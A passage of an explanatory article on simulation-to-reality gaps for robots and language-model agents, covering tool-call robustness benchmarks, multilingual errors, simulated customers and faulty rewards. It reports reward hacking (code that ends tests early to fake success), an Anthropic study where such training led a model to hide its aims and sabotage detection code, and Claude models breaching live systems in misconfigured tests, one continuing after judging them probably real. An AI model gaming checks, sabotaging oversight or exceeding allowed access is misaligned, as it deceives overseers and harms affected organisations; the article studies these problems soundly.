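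During these trials and after release, a monitor can compare the robot's inputs with its training data and slow or stop the robot when they look unfamiliar. Setting the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms can also delay real ones. If a monitor checks 50 readings a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises three false alarms a minute. Requiring ten suspicious readings in a row would remove most of them if the errors are independent, but a robot moving at 4 m/s travels 80 cm in that time. The monitor also misses dangers that look normal, such as a slippery floor that resembles a dry one. Comparing predicted with actual braking would reveal the slippery floor, but only once the robot is already braking. The robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm, such as switching to the backup controller in a safety filter.

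Stopping rules prevent developers from testing until they get the result they want. Suppose a developer decides to release a robot once it succeeds 20 times in a row. A robot that fails in 10% of runs will eventually do this, after about 72 runs on average. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using statistical tests that remain valid whenever testing stops.

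The developer should set a separate rule for when to halt a trial. If a 1% failure rate is acceptable, the developer might halt at the fourth failure within 100 runs. This would stop a robot with that failure rate only about 2% of the time, but it would let a robot with a 5% failure rate finish the 100 runs about a quarter of the time. The first failure that could injure someone should halt the trial.

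After a failure, the developer can add its cause to the simulator, check that the simulator now reproduces the failure, and revise the policy. Repairing one fault can create another, but Nehme and colleagues didn't check each simulator correction against videos of other robots. The revised policy also needs new trials, because the old policy's 300 flawless runs aren't direct evidence about the new one. If the developer keeps revising the policy until it passes the same 50 real scenes, those scenes have in effect become training data, and the developer needs new ones to estimate the failure rate.

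## The same checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. If a customer wants to return an item, for example, the agent might look up the order, check the shop's rules and issue a refund. Each tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs, such as an order number. Developers train and test these agents in simulated shops, offices and computers, where a wrong refund costs nothing. In deployment the agents deal with real customers and real software, so they have a reality gap too.

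### Four gaps

Liu and colleagues sort the differences by part of the decision process. The agent's observation is the conversation, the list of tools with their descriptions, and any results so far. Its action is a tool call, and the transition is what the tool does in response. The reward scores the outcome, which in deployment may include cost and waiting time as well as correctness.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, used the same division to disturb 199 short tasks in 22 ways. They based each disturbance on a reported bug in agent software or a published study. Then they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost:

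| Gap | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A user mistypes a tool's name, and the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Under 5 points |
| Action | Two tools share a name, but one lists the wrong arguments | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The first call times out, and the agent gives up | About 30 points |
| Reward | The agent picks a tool with "Budget" in its name, although the description gives a higher price | About 40 points |

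Developers comparing these tests have to look at the disturbances themselves, because the category names can mislead. The "reward" disturbances changed the names and descriptions that agents use to compare tools, not the reward used to train them. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that disturbances to observations and tool outputs did the most damage. That category includes what the tools return, whereas the observation row in the table covers only typos and rephrased text, so the finding need not contradict the table.

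Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the LoopTool family, accuracy on undisturbed tasks rose from 71.4% for the small version to 77.9% for the large one, but failed calls reduced accuracy by 39.6 percentage points in the large version, compared with 29.6 in the small one. The largest open model had 32 billion parameters and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The tasks were also short, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a job needs 20 correct calls and each succeeds 95% of the time, the agent completes only 36% of jobs unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

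An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulator. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that models in misconfigured tests took live systems to be part of the exercise. According to Anthropic, one model continued after concluding that the environment was probably real (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026).

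### Tool calls in other languages

Some changes in what the agent observes do far more harm than typos. Suppose a user asks in Chinese about the weather in Beijing. The agent chooses the right tool but enters the city's name in Chinese characters, and the tool accepts only English names. The agent has understood the request, yet the call fails. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with error rates from Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*:

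| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5's error rate is roughly twice as high in Chinese as in English, while Qwen3-Next's is more than eight times as high. English results are also a poor guide to how the models rank for Chinese users, since GPT-5 comes fourth of the five in English but first in Chinese.

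Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, although models have far less Igbo text to learn from. If the models had mainly failed to understand the requests, Igbo should have been the hardest. The results fit the explanation that the models copy values in the wrong language. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a name copied from an Igbo request is probably more likely to match the English one.

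Training can reduce this error. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of correct calls. Reinforcement learning added little, though it better preserved the model's general reasoning. When there are few possible values, engineers can also prevent the error by making the tool accept only entries from a fixed list.

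Other language errors need different solutions. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) tested voice customer-service agents that must find each customer's record. Exact lookups succeeded in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and only 26–56% of Korean calls. Mandarin and Korean callers gave their family name first, as is usual in those languages, and the agents often entered it as the given name, which made the lookup fail even when the English spelling was correct.

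The same request can contain less information in some languages than in others. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a user with two American contacts asks Claude Opus 4.7 to delete "my contact from the US". The English singular shows that the user means one person, so the agent notices the conflict and asks which. It passed all three attempts in English and two of three in Spanish, but none in Mandarin, Japanese or Indonesian, where a noun need not show whether it means one or several. A built-in rule requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything when several records match would work in every language.

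The same study found that the language model judging the answers sometimes rejected correct content in another language while accepting the same content in English. Some of the measured gap between languages may therefore come from the scoring.

Translating the tools' descriptions did less harm. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the average success rate fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% with descriptions in five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

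### Simulated users

Customer-service agents usually practise on customers played by another language model. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the model playing the customer receives written instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and talks to an agent that can use a shop's or an airline's software. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the same agent, GPT-5.2, but replaced the simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 participants in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers.

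They scored each simulator's likeness to people on six measures. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer seeks clarification, and reactions to errors. Each combines several features, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the value for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

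which is 100 when the two are equal. People wrote such short messages in 29% of turns and GPT-4o in 1%, for a score of about 7. The remaining measures compare the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and the ratings that each gave the agent afterwards. The average of all six is the User-Sim Index.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. More capable models did not generally simulate customers more realistically, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models that other developers had trained specifically to imitate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

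Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The transcripts suggest that simulated customers were easier to help. The person returning the air purifier gave only a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences what it did and didn't know and finished in three. Simulated customers were also more polite than people and less likely to accuse the agent. An agent tested on them rarely has to cope with impatience or missing information.

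The index gives style as much weight as success rates, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better test. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o 71.2, but the agent's success rates with GPT-5.1 differed from those with people by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. A developer who wants to predict success rates would do better with GPT-4o.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers could be either lower or higher than its success rate with real people. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate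 of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 60% tasks. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so further simulated runs would be more likely to raise the score on these tasks than to lower it to 39%.

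The agent's success rate in the study also depended on who the user was. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

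Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulators but only 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began with the customer, who might misunderstand the instructions or follow only part of them, and a deployed agent has to handle such customers too.

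The studies differ on whether better instructions would help. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest errors by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

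Both studies used people playing the role of customers, and real customers may behave differently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then checking the results with people on a smaller set of tasks. This resembles the method of correcting many simulated robot runs with a few real ones.

### What faulty rewards teach

The participants' opinions often contradicted τ-bench's automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, because customers can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record, and the check may reject a valid solution that its designers didn't foresee. But an agent trained on the check's results will learn to pass the check.

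Coding environments have similar faults. Suppose an environment gives a reward whenever the test program ends without reporting an error. An agent can earn it by solving the problem or by writing code that stops the test program early and signals success. If real solutions pass 40% of the time and the trick always passes, training favours the trick. Developers call this reward hacking. As in the theory of corrupted rewards, the agent can't tell from the reward alone that anything is wrong.

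In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these hacks. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in ways that no environment had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes hid its aims behind apparently good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

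The researchers first tried a standard remedy, safety training on ordinary chat requests. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. This is a coverage problem, because the safety training left out the situations in which the misbehaviour occurred. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to less misbehaviour of other kinds.

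The experiment shows that a faulty reward can have wide effects, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the tricks in advance. A separate study of inoculation prompting on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that developers may struggle to predict which prompts will work. The blog also cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which using such prompts during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking itself. A more direct solution for a known loophole is to run the tests where the agent's code can't interfere with them.

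### Why code and mathematics lead

In the Understanding AI article that compares walking with hammering, Timothy Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has advanced unevenly in office work. A programming language has exact rules, so a program behaves much the same in a training environment as in use. In mathematics, developers can have a model write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Most other professions depend on clients, colleagues and events outside the computer, which nobody can simulate well. Lee says AI agents overran software engineering in 2026, but for this reason he doubts they will do the same to fields such as law and finance in 2027.

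The argument combines two separate advantages. Running a program gives the agent accurate transitions, while a proof checker gives it an accurate reward. Coding environments usually have accurate transitions, but the Anthropic experiment shows that they can lack an accurate reward. A program can also pass every test and still not be what the customer wanted. The lead may also have other explanations, such as the large amount of public code available for training.

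Results on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations, are evidence of progress beyond code and mathematics. According to Understanding AI, the best model scored 47.6% when the benchmark appeared in 2025, and the best models now score more than 85%. These tasks have no exact simulator, so the gains suggest that models can improve quickly even at work that can't be checked exactly. They are weaker evidence about jobs that depend on other people, because in each task the model only has to produce one document from another, such as a list of likely errors from a spreadsheet of orders. It doesn't have to find out what a client wants or respond when the client objects.

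The τ-bench studies test that harder part, though only in customer service. The agent did worse with people than with most simulators, which is consistent with Lee's argument, but it completed nearly two-thirds of the tasks. Robots trained in simulation have also learned to handle real hammers, even though contact is hard to simulate. Poor simulation seems to slow progress and make test scores less reliable, but it doesn't stop progress. Lee's forecast for 2027 has not yet been tested.

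### Training on varied tools and failures

Liu and colleagues propose domain randomisation for language-model agents, varying tools and failures instead of friction and mass. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested part of this idea on a 3-billion-parameter model. They kept an existing reinforcement-learning method but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. These contained typos, rephrased text, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed tool calls.

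| | Clean training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on disturbed tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Loss from duplicate or similar tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Loss from misleading names and descriptions | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Loss from failed calls | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The varied training did not reduce performance on undisturbed tasks, and it removed about a quarter of the performance loss caused by misleading descriptions. It made no difference on tasks with duplicate tools, although the training data included them. The result in the last row is surprising because the training data contained no failed calls.

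The paper attributes this to persistence. After a failed call, the model trained on clean data gave up in 380 test runs and made a wrong call in 428. The model given varied training gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 460. The second model therefore retried more often, and some of its extra attempts were wrong.

Whether persistence helps depends on the failure. The benchmark gives full credit for calling the correct tool again after any error, even one that means the agent lacks permission. In deployment, repeating that call would achieve nothing, and an agent that kept looking for a way around the restriction could do harm. Retrying after a timeout is also risky because the first attempt may have gone through, so an agent that retries a payment could charge a customer twice. Engineers can prevent this, whatever the agent has learned, by giving each payment a unique number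 and having the payment system ignore repeated numbers.

In a further test, training on some kinds of disturbance helped a little with another kind, but training on that kind directly helped more. Training on typos, rephrased text and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

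The training method also mattered. When calls failed, a same-sized model trained only to imitate clean examples lost 57.7 points, compared with 31.5 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model had no examples of recovery to copy, like the racing policies trained on a human's perfect laps. Supervised training did work well for arguments in the wrong language, where examples can include exactly what the model should write.

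These results come from one small model and single-step tasks. Randomising users is harder than randomising tools, because an impatient customer is harder to imitate than a timeout. The unsuccessful attempt to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer suggests that added variety can move a simulator further from real people. Developers could instead vary simulated users within ranges measured from real conversations, and reserve other conversations for testing.

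Liu and colleagues also propose checking each tool call before it runs, much as a safety filter checks a robot's commands. Such a check can enforce a refund limit or block access to systems that aren't on an approved list. It can't detect that a permitted refund would go to the wrong customer unless the engineer gives it access to the order and a rule for comparing the refund with the order.
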